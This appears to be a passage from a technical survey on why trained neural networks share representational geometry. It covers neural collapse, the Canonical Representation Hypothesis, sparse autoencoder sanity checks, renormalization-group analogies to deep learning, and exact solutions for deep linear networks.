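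For transformers, the evidence is a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, where the months form a circle and the years an open curve, much as the theory predicts. Some differences come from the model's design. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. Others come from context. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, but Gemma's representations separate the two meanings when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The proofs cover only word vectors, and the team did not retrain a transformer on altered text. The match therefore shows that word counts could explain Gemma's circle, but it does not rule out other causes.

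### The same data at different widths

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found a similar circle in a network and could make it disappear without changing the data. They used the toy model of superposition, but replaced its artificial independent features with real ones, each marking whether one of 10,000 common words appears in a passage of Wikipedia.

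When features are correlated, overlap between their directions can help the network rather than add noise that the ReLU has to remove. For example, "December" partly activates "Christmas", which is usually correct because the two words often appear together. The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent direction, and the network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word present. In 81 per cent of the passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that correlated features sometimes merge, but they had studied much simpler correlations.

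Whether the network uses these correlations depends on its width and on weight decay. Prieto and colleagues first trained networks on 12 artificial features with circular correlations:

| Width m | Arrangement of the 12 features |
|---|---|
| below 6 | a circle, as in the data |
| 6 to 10 | opposite pairs |
| 12 | perpendicular directions, with no visible structure |

On the Wikipedia passages, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at a layer width of 200. The clusters faded at 800 but returned with weight decay. This is because giving each of V features its own direction of length 1 takes a total squared weight of about V, whereas copying the m strongest patterns of correlation takes only m. Both a narrow layer and weight decay therefore favour the geometry of the data, so whether the circle in the corpus appears in the weights depends on the learner.

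Circles can also arise with no correlations between inputs. Networks trained on modular addition (adding on a clock face) see each pair of numbers only once, yet they place the numbers on circles. Similarly, when Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, its representations of the cities contained a map. A linear probe predicted the locations of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98, and removing the map's dimensions cut the network's accuracy from 98 to 22 per cent. These shapes come from the task, because the networks need sines, cosines and coordinates to compute the answers.

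### Neural collapse

Some geometry does not reflect the meaning of the data at all. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers that continued training after they had almost stopped making errors on the training set. In the last layer, the representations of all images in a class moved towards a single point, the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means approached a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. The vectors the classifier uses to score each class lined up with these means. As a result, the network assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean.

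With three classes, the class means form a triangle and are 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, they are about 96 degrees apart. If the classes include cats, dogs and trucks, a fully collapsed network represents cats as no closer to dogs than to trucks.

The shape follows from the loss. Suppose each of K classes has a mean μ_i of length 1, and the classifier uses the same vectors multiplied by a scale s. The cross-entropy loss, which is low when the correct class has a high probability, is then

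log[1 + Σ exp(s(μ_i·μ_j − 1))]

for an image of class i, where the sum runs over the other classes j. Lower overlaps μ_i·μ_j mean a lower loss. But the squared length of μ_1 + … + μ_K is K plus all the overlaps, and it can't be negative, so the average overlap is at least −1/(K − 1). Because the loss is convex, unequal overlaps cost more than equal ones with the same average. The best arrangement gives every pair an overlap of exactly −1/(K − 1), which is a regular simplex. The derivation uses the number of classes and nothing about what they contain.

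Weight decay keeps the vectors finite, since a larger s would otherwise always lower the loss. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) treats the last layer's representations as freely adjustable. It proves that with cross-entropy and weight decay, only simplexes reach the lowest loss, and the loss has no other local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

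*Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2020) stresses that the simplex needs at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens with 4,096 dimensions can't meet this condition. For such cases, *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) derives a different arrangement, which minimizes the largest overlap between any two classes. The standard theory also assumes that classes are equally common, whereas token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law.

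Neural collapse also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 small image classifiers and compared two optimizers, Adam and AdamW. Both rescale each entry of the gradient and use weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling, while AdamW applies it separately.

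This small difference matters because a simplex is balanced, so the classifier's vectors must add up to zero. Plain gradient descent achieves this almost automatically, because it moves each class's vector in proportion to the difference between the correct probability and the predicted one. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the moves add up to zero, and weight decay shrinks whatever sum remains. Rescaling each entry breaks this cancellation. Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum settles at a positive value in a simplified version of AdamW. In the matching version of Adam, weight decay is part of the gradient and can bring the sum back to zero.

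In one typical comparison, the mismatch between the classifier's vectors and the class means ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. Gradually shifting weight decay from one form to the other changed this mismatch smoothly but left accuracy on new images about the same. The class means are less sensitive to the optimizer than the whole phenomenon. They were closer to a simplex in the best-aligned AdamW run than in the best-aligned Adam run, even though the AdamW classifier still didn't line up with them.

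Neural collapse complicates the search for universal representations. Two fully collapsed classifiers trained on the same classes would have identical similarity structures, and so a centred kernel alignment (CKA) score of 1, just because they minimised the same loss. This match would not be evidence that they had learned the same facts about the world.

### The Canonical Representation Hypothesis

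Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose relations of this kind for most hidden layers, whatever the task. Take a layer that multiplies its input h_a by weights W to give h_b, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to an activation vector. At each end of the layer there are three matrices:

- H, the average of hhᵀ, which describes how the activations vary;
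- G, the average of ggᵀ, which describes how sensitive the loss is to them;
- Z, which is WWᵀ at the output and WᵀW at the input.

According to the Canonical Representation Hypothesis, training makes all three proportional to one another at both ends, which gives six relations. For example, if H is proportional to G, activations vary most in the directions that affect the loss most.

The derivation balances two effects. Training uses small random batches of examples, and the noise this causes spreads the activations out, while weight decay shrinks them. Once the average of hhᵀ stops changing at the output,

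(learning term) − 2γH + ηz²G = 0,

where γ is the strength of weight decay, η is the step size and z is the mean squared length of h_a. If the weights have also settled at a minimum, the learning term becomes proportional to Z and to H, so G must be proportional to H as well. The argument does not depend on the particular architecture or loss, but it does assume that the vectors' lengths hardly vary between examples. For a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, and under one further condition on the gradients, the six relations are equivalent to neural collapse.

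To test the relations, Ziyin and colleagues measured the correlation between the matrices' entries, where 1 means exact proportionality. In the last layers of an image classifier, all six correlations exceeded 0.7 early in training and kept rising. Fully connected networks met the relations closely when weight decay was strong. In a transformer with 100 million parameters, H and G were more similar to each other than the pairs used for comparison, such as the activations of different parts of the same layer. Earlier layers usually fit worse, as one would expect if their weights never settle completely.

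When the full hypothesis fails, a weaker version predicts that the matrices are powers of one another, with positive exponents between 1/3 and 3. In the transformer, the exponent relating H to G was about 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 after that. The weaker version is much harder to refute, because the range of allowed exponents is wide and the theory permits at least 22 combinations of relations. The proof assumes ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Since neural collapse is a special case of the six relations, the results for AdamW suggest that the relations also depend on the optimizer.

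Even if the hypothesis is right, the data still play an important role. The six relations constrain H, G and Z jointly, but the data and the task determine which directions are large in all three. Similarly, the gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without fixing any of them.

### Dictionaries from untrained transformers

A sparse autoencoder should find learned features only in a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described each latent from examples and used the description to predict where else the latent would be active.

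In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. They fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced every token's vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

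Random weights can preserve structure from the input, as in the comparisons of untrained models. If a token's vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines new directions with the same strengths. An autoencoder can find those directions even though W is random. In simulations, random layers with a ReLU also seemed to make their inputs sparser.

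In random models, however, most latents were active on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A latent that responds to one token is active as often as that token appears, so the frequencies of such latents would follow Zipf's law because token frequencies do. Measuring latent frequencies in a random transformer would show how much of the power law in latent frequencies arises without training.

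Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a measure that better distinguishes trained transformers from those with random weights. They looked at how latents after a computation depend on latents before it, rather than at the latents themselves. Each latent always depended on fewer earlier ones in the trained transformers, so the effect of training is clearer in the computation than in the activations.

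Another test is to randomise the autoencoder and keep the trained model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values or kept them close to those values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, one of the restrictions still leaves a lot of room for learning. It requires each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6. That is large in a space of over 2,000 dimensions, where random directions overlap by about 0.02.

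### Measuring the shares

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, changed both the corpus and the learner and measured the effect on how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. A model's vectors for these numbers, taken in order, contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The patterns appear as spikes in a Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly each period is present.

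By the tests above, the spikes come from the data. They appeared in every language model and set of word vectors that the team examined. They also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the corpus, probably because people favour round numbers. The spikes remained when every number in the text was replaced with one drawn at random in the same overall proportions.

Fu and colleagues also tested a more useful property by training linear probes to read a number's last digit from its vector. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger spike than a transformer, but its probe performed at chance. A spike only requires the average vectors for the ten digits to differ, whereas a successful probe also requires numbers that share a last digit to lie close together.

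| What changed | Probe score |
|---|---|
| nothing (transformer with the Muon optimizer) | 85.4 |
| **Corpus** | |
| at most eight numbers in each passage | 77.2 |
| only one number in each passage | 45.0 |
| numbers exchanged between passages | 28.8 |
| every number replaced at random | about 0 |
| **Learner** | |
| AdamW instead of Muon | 72.1 |
| Mamba-2, a recurrent network, instead of a transformer | 76.7 |
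| LSTM with AdamW | about 0 |

Changing the optimizer lowers the score by 13 points, and separating numbers from their original contexts lowers it by 57. But the most drastic change to the corpus and the least suitable architecture each eliminate the regularity, so the share due to the data depends on which corpora and learners one compares. The LSTM's failure comes from its lack of residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past it), since the probe succeeded once they were added.

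The same property can arise without any natural text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into three-digit blocks in both the input and the output, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimizers. Each block of the answer wraps around to zero at 1,000, so the task itself is periodic. When every number fitted into one block, the patterns varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. In base 15, the probes succeeded for periods 3, 5 and 15, so the periods in models trained on arithmetic depend on the number base.

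## The renormalization group as a model of deep learning

Near their critical points, fluids and magnets follow power laws with the same exponents, although they consist of very different parts. The renormalization group (RG) explains why by tracking how the description of a system changes as one averages out fine detail. Deep networks also seem to replace fine detail with a coarser description, as when an image model turns pixels into the label "dog". Since the early 2010s, physicists have asked whether this resemblance is more than superficial. If it is, RG could explain why some regularities in networks persist when the data, architecture or optimizer changes and others don't.

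### Summing out every second spin

The Ising model is a standard model of a magnet. In one dimension, it consists of a row of spins s_i, each +1 or −1, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K·Σ s_i·s_(i+1)). The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree, and it falls as the temperature rises.

We can describe the chain more coarsely by adding up the probabilities for both values of every second spin. For the spin between s₁ and s₃, this gives

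e^(K(s₁+s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁+s₃)),

which is 2·cosh(2K) if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they disagree. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, whose coupling K′ has to give the same ratio, e^(2K′) = cosh(2K). This is equivalent to

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

The formula has a simple interpretation. The correlation between neighbouring spins is tanh K, and correlations multiply along the chain, so spins two places apart have a correlation of tanh² K. Once the spin between them is gone, they are neighbours. Starting from K = 1 and repeating the step gives:

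| Original spacings between neighbours | K | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A fixed point is a value of K that the step leaves unchanged. The fixed points are K = 0, where the spins are independent, and K = ∞, where they all agree. Repeating the step moves every finite K toward 0, so any chain with finite K looks like a row of independent coin flips from far enough away. This is why a one-dimensional magnet loses its magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero.

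In two dimensions there is another fixed point between these extremes. It describes the critical point, where correlations extend over all distances. The calculation is also harder, because summing out spins creates new couplings between more distant spins. A common approximation is to group the spins into blocks. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) describes a version in which each block spin is the average of a 2 × 2 square of spins.

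### Relevant parameters and universality classes

Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies a deviation by a constant factor b^y, where b is the factor by which the spacing grows. A parameter is relevant if y is positive, which makes deviations grow. It is irrelevant if y is negative and marginal if y is zero. With b = 2, ten steps make a deviation with y = 1 about a thousand times larger and one with y = −2 about a million times smaller.

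Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, work out an example with images. They assume that the negative logarithm of an image's probability is a sum of terms. The term with coefficient y₀ depends on the brightness, the one with y₁ on how sharply brightness changes from place to place, and later ones on ever finer variation. Replacing each block of b × b pixels by its suitably scaled average changes the coefficients to

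y_i′ = b^(2−2i)·y_i.

With 2 × 2 blocks, each round quadruples y₀, leaves y₁ unchanged, and divides y₂ by 4 and y₃ by 16. After five rounds, y₂ is about a thousandth of its original size. A network that only has to distinguish coarse properties of such images can ignore the terms after y₁, however many terms the full description has.

The same reasoning explains the exponents. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature, and suppose that it is the only relevant parameter. Let ξ be the correlation length, the distance over which spins influence one another. Each step divides ξ by b, because the spacing has grown, and multiplies t by b^y. After enough steps t is about 1 and ξ is an ordinary number of spacings. By then the spacing has grown by a factor of t^(−1/y), so the original correlation length must have been proportional to

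ξ ∝ t^(−1/y).

The material's microscopic details affect irrelevant parameters, which have shrunk to almost nothing by this stage. The exponent depends only on y, which is a property of the fixed point. All systems that flow to the same fixed point therefore have the same exponents and form a universality class. The class usually depends only on the number of dimensions, the symmetry and the range of the interactions. Other details still affect the critical temperature and the coefficients of the power laws.

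Universality in this sense concerns exponents, whereas cross-model universality concerns features or geometry.

### Stacked Boltzmann machines

The best-known link to deep learning is Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014). They studied restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network in which visible units v hold the data and hidden units h summarise that data. Each combination of v and h has a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), where the energy function E contains the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the machine generates visible patterns with about the same probabilities as in the data. The values of the hidden units then serve as data for the next machine in a stack.

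The physicist Leo Kadanoff had proposed an approximate form of RG that also introduces new spins h. A function T(v,h) links them to the old spins v. If H(v) is the energy of the old spins, the energy H′(h) of the new ones follows from

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ e^(T(v,h) − H(v)),

where the sum runs over all arrangements of v. Mehta and Schwab set

T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v).

The two H(v) terms cancel, leaving the sum of e^(−E(v,h)), which is proportional to the machine's probability for h. The hidden units therefore have exactly the same distribution as the renormalized spins.

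This step is valid for any energy function, so it holds even for a machine with random weights. Training matters for whether Kadanoff's transformation is exact. It is exact if e^(T(v,h)), summed over h, equals 1 for every v, and under the mapping this happens when the machine reproduces the data perfectly. In practice neither procedure is exact, and Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that the approximations differ. Kadanoff's scheme matches the free energy, a single number for the whole system, while a Boltzmann machine is trained to match the probability of every pattern.

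They also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a two-dimensional Ising model slightly above its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, although the architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours. Patterns reconstructed from the top 25 units resembled the originals at large scales. This is suggestive, but the training included a penalty that favours few connections, and in an Ising model the most useful connections are to nearby spins. A stronger test would have compared the couplings between the units in each layer with those that RG predicts.

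### The dispute over the mapping

Exactness in Kadanoff's sense does not guarantee that the new spins preserve anything useful. If T is the same constant for every v and h, chosen to satisfy the condition, the free energy stays the same, but the new spins are uniformly random and independent of the old ones.

Lin and Tegmark argued in the first version of their paper that the mapping was invalid and gave what they considered a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that Lin and Tegmark had misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure and that the example was compatible with the mapping. They agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough, because measurable quantities such as magnetisation depend on how the free energy changes when a parameter varies. A reasonable scheme therefore has to preserve more of the distribution.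 Their reply defends the mapping as mathematics, but it also implies that the mapping alone can't show that a network keeps the right information.

In the final version of the paper, Lin and colleagues make a broader objection. They argue that RG has little to do with finding patterns in unlabelled data, as Boltzmann machines do, because it makes sense only after someone has chosen what to predict. Temperature is nearly all one needs to know about a liquid's 10²³ particles to predict whether Alice will burn her finger on it, but it might be useless for predicting something else. They regard RG as a way of extracting large-scale properties, such as temperature, as features for supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples. They add that whether to call a procedure renormalization is a matter of semantics, unless the idea of fixed points leads to concrete insights about learning.

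Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, disagreed with both sides. They pointed out that what a network keeps depends on its training objective, so no general statement about networks and RG can be right. Their example was a physical model of dimers, which cover a grid like dominoes, with noise added as correlated pairs of spins. A Boltzmann machine trained in the usual way and given only a few hidden units would keep the noise pairs and lose the dimers in the first step, which contradicts the claim that training generally produces a physically meaningful coarse-graining. But the objective can be changed, and theirs rewards hidden units for carrying information about distant parts of the system, which is much closer to what physicists want from RG.

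### Scale, detail and fixed points in a network

Applying RG to a network requires a notion of scale. In a magnet, scale is distance, and RG merges neighboring spins. Hidden neurons have no positions, and swapping two in the same layer along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) list several candidates for scale, including the length of a stretch of text, the noise level in an image generator and the order in which a network learns patterns. They exclude width and dataset size, which they consider settings of the system rather than directions along which to coarsen it. The candidates need not agree, and nobody has shown that one of them is the natural choice.

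Depth usually represents scale in the analogy, but it isn't clear that deeper layers discard the right detail. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of a page, so a language model that kept only the large-scale properties of a text would fail. Many networks also have layers at least as wide as their input, which don't have to discard anything. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that Lin and colleagues' account leaves out the most interesting question, which is how networks find functions that recognise dog-scale objects from pixel-scale input. The image calculation shows that a small network could be enough, but not that gradient descent would find it.

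The most serious problem is the lack of a fixed point. Physicists apply the same transformation repeatedly, and Lin and colleagues define RG as requiring the energy to keep its form while only its parameters change. In an ordinary network every layer has different weights, so 30 layers apply 30 different transformations. Without a fixed point there is no y to calculate, and the explanation for shared exponents no longer applies.

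Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, avoid this problem by looking at the end of training. They prove that the parameters describing a network's last hidden layer converge to the RG fixed point of its input data. However, the theorem assumes that such a fixed point exists and that training leaves certain correlations in the network's output unchanged. It also covers only data whose probability depends on the distance from the origin, so there are no neighbouring pixels or words to merge. In earlier work, they used the one-dimensional Ising chain as data and found that the corresponding coupling went to 0, as RG predicts. Every finite coupling flows to 0, so that limit contains no information about which chain the data came from.

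### Renormalizing a trained network

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, use RG to calculate something, namely how loss falls with the number of training examples P. They write the function that a very wide network has learned as a sum of patterns, called modes, numbered from the easiest to learn to the hardest. How easily the network learns mode k depends on an eigenvalue λ_k, which falls as k^(−(1+α)). The network learns the fraction

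λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of mode k, where κ is the amount of noise in training. The fraction is close to 1 for low modes and close to 0 for high ones, and it passes one half at

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

Their scheme coarse-grains these modes by removing the hardest ones, averaging over all the values they could take. It then stretches the numbering of the remaining modes until the list is as long as before. Earlier RG schemes for trained networks lacked this rescaling step, which is needed to compare the parameters before and after and classify them as relevant or irrelevant.

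If the squared strength of mode k in the target function falls as k^(−(1+β)), the modes beyond k_P add up to a loss proportional to k_P^(−β), by the same sum as for weak superposition. Random variation in the trained network adds a second term. The predicted loss therefore has two parts, which fall as

P^(−β/(1+α)) and P^(−α/(1+α)).

For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the exponents are 0.25 and 0.17, which already follow from the theory of infinitely wide networks. RG adds the effect of an interaction between modes, of strength U, which can come from finite width or a different loss function. The interaction is relevant, so it grows with every coarse-graining step. But with more data, the network can learn more modes, so there are fewer to remove and the interaction grows less. Its contributions to the loss fall with exponents of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.50, all faster than the slowest main term, whose exponent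 is 0.17.

Two networks that differ only in U therefore become more alike as P grows, but very slowly. In this example, the largest correction shrinks relative to the main term as P^(−1/6), so reducing that ratio tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues accept that the correction could matter at any realistic dataset size.

They tested the theory by simulating noisy training on artificial data with these values of α and β. The theory predicted the error for each mode more accurately with the interaction than without it or with a simpler approximation to it. In another test they halved the data from 1,000 examples to 500 and used the RG equations to adjust κ and U. The errors on the shared modes then matched those of the larger system. The plotted loss curves compare the formulas with a numerical solution of the same equations, so they check the mathematics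 and not the behaviour of a network. They left comparisons with real networks to future work.

The calculation supports only a limited form of universality. Differences in U fade, but α and β, which depend on the data and the architecture, still determine the exponents. In the universality class that Liu and Gore propose for language models, by contrast, a wide range of datasets share the same exponents, though Liu and Gore did not derive the class from a fixed point. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also found no counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which governs critical points in ordinary magnets and fluids. The modes are discrete and their interaction isn't local, so the equations change as the coarse-graining proceeds. Even the interaction's growth has a range of exponents instead of a single one, such as 1.4 to 2.4 when α = 0.2 and β = 1.2.

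### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues want to use RG to improve the tools for studying networks. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no test, and they say they are not claiming that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. They distinguish the coarse-graining a network learns from the coarse-graining a researcher imposes afterwards, for instance by clustering neurons or choosing the size of a dictionary. A good tool would match the resolution of the researcher's coarse-graining to that of the network's.

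Their clearest example of learned coarse-graining is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. The noise level acts as the scale, since heavy noise hides textures but leaves the overall composition visible. They use feature splitting in sparse autoencoders as an example of imposed coarse-graining, as when a "scientist" latent splits into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and others. The comparison is incomplete, because larger dictionaries also contain latents that merge several from smaller dictionaries, whereas a finer resolution should only split them.

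The proposal allows for coarse-graining tokens, weights, activations or the data, and it makes no quantitative predictions yet. Its main goal is to bound how much the discarded details could change the network's behaviour. Such a guarantee would answer the objection that a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training. It would also be hard to obtain, because the rhyme shows that fine details of wording are sometimes relevant.

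### Block spins and grokking

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied block spins to the neurons of a trained network. It studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The networks had 500 hidden neurons and learned to add numbers modulo 97. Their accuracy on new examples rose fastest after about 145 epochs, or passes through the training data.

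Because neurons have no positions, the team had to construct some. They calculated how strongly each pair of neurons interacts in affecting the loss, then arranged the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones were close together. The nearest pairs were on average about twice as strongly coupled as the most distant ones, while a random order showed no such pattern. The team measured the average coupling between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours, then merged adjacent neurons into 250 blocks and measured both averages again. Using 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, they fitted a linear map from the old averages to the new ones. Its eigenvalues were 1.57 and −1.62, so both directions counted as relevant.

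The standard formulas turn these eigenvalues into five critical exponents. The team also estimated each exponent directly from training runs, treating the epoch as a kind of inverse temperature and weight decay as a magnetic field:

| What the exponent describes | From block spins | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| variance of the loss between runs | 0.556 | 0.549 |
| change in the total squared weight | 0.503 | 0.545 |
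| variance of the total squared weight | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| how the transition sharpens with the modulus | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| response to weight decay at epoch 145 | 1.870 | 2.001 |

The values differ by 1 to 10 per cent, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. All five predictions come from two eigenvalues, so they are not independent. The first three direct estimates each use a range in which the distance from epoch 145 grows only about threefold, far too little to establish a power law. The fit used to calculate the eigenvalues also depends on very few points, because the combination at the centre has a weight of 1, its neighbours have weights of 0.21 or 0.05, and all 65 weights add up to only about 1.6.

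Whether the two directions are relevant also depends on a convention. Chen and colleagues represent a block by the mean of its two neurons' values. Had they used the sum, by the same reasoning every block coupling would be a quarter as large, the eigenvalues would be 0.39 and −0.40, and both directions would be irrelevant. Physicists scale the block variables so that a fixed point exists. Chen and colleagues instead fitted the map around the epoch at which accuracy rises fastest, without locating a fixed point. The negative eigenvalue is another warning sign, because it means that a deviation changes sign with each step. They attribute the negative sign to describing all the couplings with only two numbers, and use the eigenvalue's absolute value.

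The best evidence comes from 350 further runs with seven moduli, in which the accuracy curves nearly coincided after the team rescaled them with the predicted exponent of 1.444. The best-fitting values were 1.39 and 1.50. But this test changes the size of the task and keeps the number of neurons at 500, while the block spins reduce the number of neurons. The team assumes that the same exponent governs both. Grokking also may not be the right kind of transition. An earlier theory by Rubin and colleagues describes it in some two-layer networks as first-order, meaning an abrupt jump, and ordinary first-order transitions have no diverging correlation length from which to derive such exponents.

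Repeating the blocking, from 250 blocks to 125 and then 62, could show whether there is a fixed point. Near a fixed point, successive steps would look the same after some fixed rescaling of the couplings. If the eigenvalues changed from step to step, they would describe these particular networks at one resolution and could not be critical exponents.

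## Deriving representations from first principles

The most direct way to explain a regularity in trained networks is to solve the equations of training and calculate the resulting representation. Researchers can do this exactly for a few very simple networks. For realistic networks, they have empirical patterns, proofs that assume part of the answer, and models that reproduce a pattern without deriving it.

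### The deep linear network

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. With two layers it computes y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns because the two matrices are multiplied together. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found a formula for the whole course of training.

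Suppose the network receives the name of a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose and has to list its properties. This example extends one in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Singular value decomposition splits this table of names and properties into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the names, such as animals against plants, to a pattern across the properties. A mode's strength s measures how much of the table it accounts for.

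Let w₁ be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and w₂ the weight from the hidden layer to its output pattern. The network has learned the mode when the product a = w₁w₂ equals s. With small steps, gradient descent on the squared error gives

τ·dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and τ·dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂),

where τ is one over the learning rate. If the two weights start out equal, then τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a), and the solution is

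a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting value of a. This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 2 gets there at about 1.9τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.5τ. The four modes in the example behave as follows:

| Mode | Strength s | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| what all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
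| animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
| canary against salmon | 1 | 3.5τ |
| oak against rose | 1 | 3.5τ |

At 2.8τ, the network has learned 90 per cent of the difference between animals and plants but only 21 per cent of the difference between the canary and the salmon.

The derivation gives the midpoint and slope of each S-shaped curve from a₀ and s, and anyone can calculate s from the data before training starts. Someone who had only measured the curves would have to choose both values to fit them. The derivation also predicts results under conditions that were not measured. If a₀ were a thousand times smaller, modes of strength 2 and 1 would be half learned at 3.6τ and 6.9τ. If the network had no hidden layer, each mode would grow as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every mode would be half learned at 0.7τ, whatever its strength. This shows that the hidden layer causes strong modes to be learned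 first, which fitting a single network's curves could not have shown.

The solution also gives the hidden representation, in which an item's coordinate for each mode is its value in that mode's input pattern multiplied by √a. The data determine these coordinates only up to a rotation of the hidden layer, so two networks with different small random initial weights should have the same distances between items, though their individual neurons should respond differently. If the initial weights are large, the hidden layer can also be stretched, and the distances can differ too. The theory therefore derives one claim about cross-model universality, on the condition that the initial weights are small.

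### What carries over to nonlinear networks

The formula assumes whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and equally variable. It also assumes that each mode starts with tiny, equal weights in both layers, along its own direction in the hidden layer, so that modes don't compete. Saxe and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by simulating linear networks that started from small random weights. These networks followed the formula closely, with a short delay while the modes competed. So did a nonlinear network with tanh units, whose output is an S-shaped function of their input, though they warn that this result probably depends on the task.

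The linear theory's qualitative predictions carry over to nonlinear networks better than its exact learning times, which may differ. Nonlinear networks also show long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, and they often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Saxe and colleagues compared the linear solution with an older simulation of a nonlinear network that learned about animals and plants, and both separated the broad categories before the narrow ones. But a linear network can't learn a rule such as "one or the other but not both", so its solution leaves out most of what makes networks useful. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) tries to address this limitation with a theory of ReLU networks built from linear modules.

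### Conserved quantities

The equations for w₁ and w₂ also imply a conserved quantity. Multiplying the first by w₁ and the second by w₂ makes their right-hand sides equal, so w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate and w₁² − w₂² stays constant. For whole layers, the conserved quantity is W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. According to Simon and colleagues, this conservation seemed like a curiosity of linear networks until later work traced it to symmetry and found similar quantities in nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues had already explained the simplest case with Noether's theorem, which links continuous symmetries in physics to conserved quantities.

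The argument is short for a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, and therefore also the loss L. Since L is constant along this direction,

w·∇_w L − v·∇_v L = 0.

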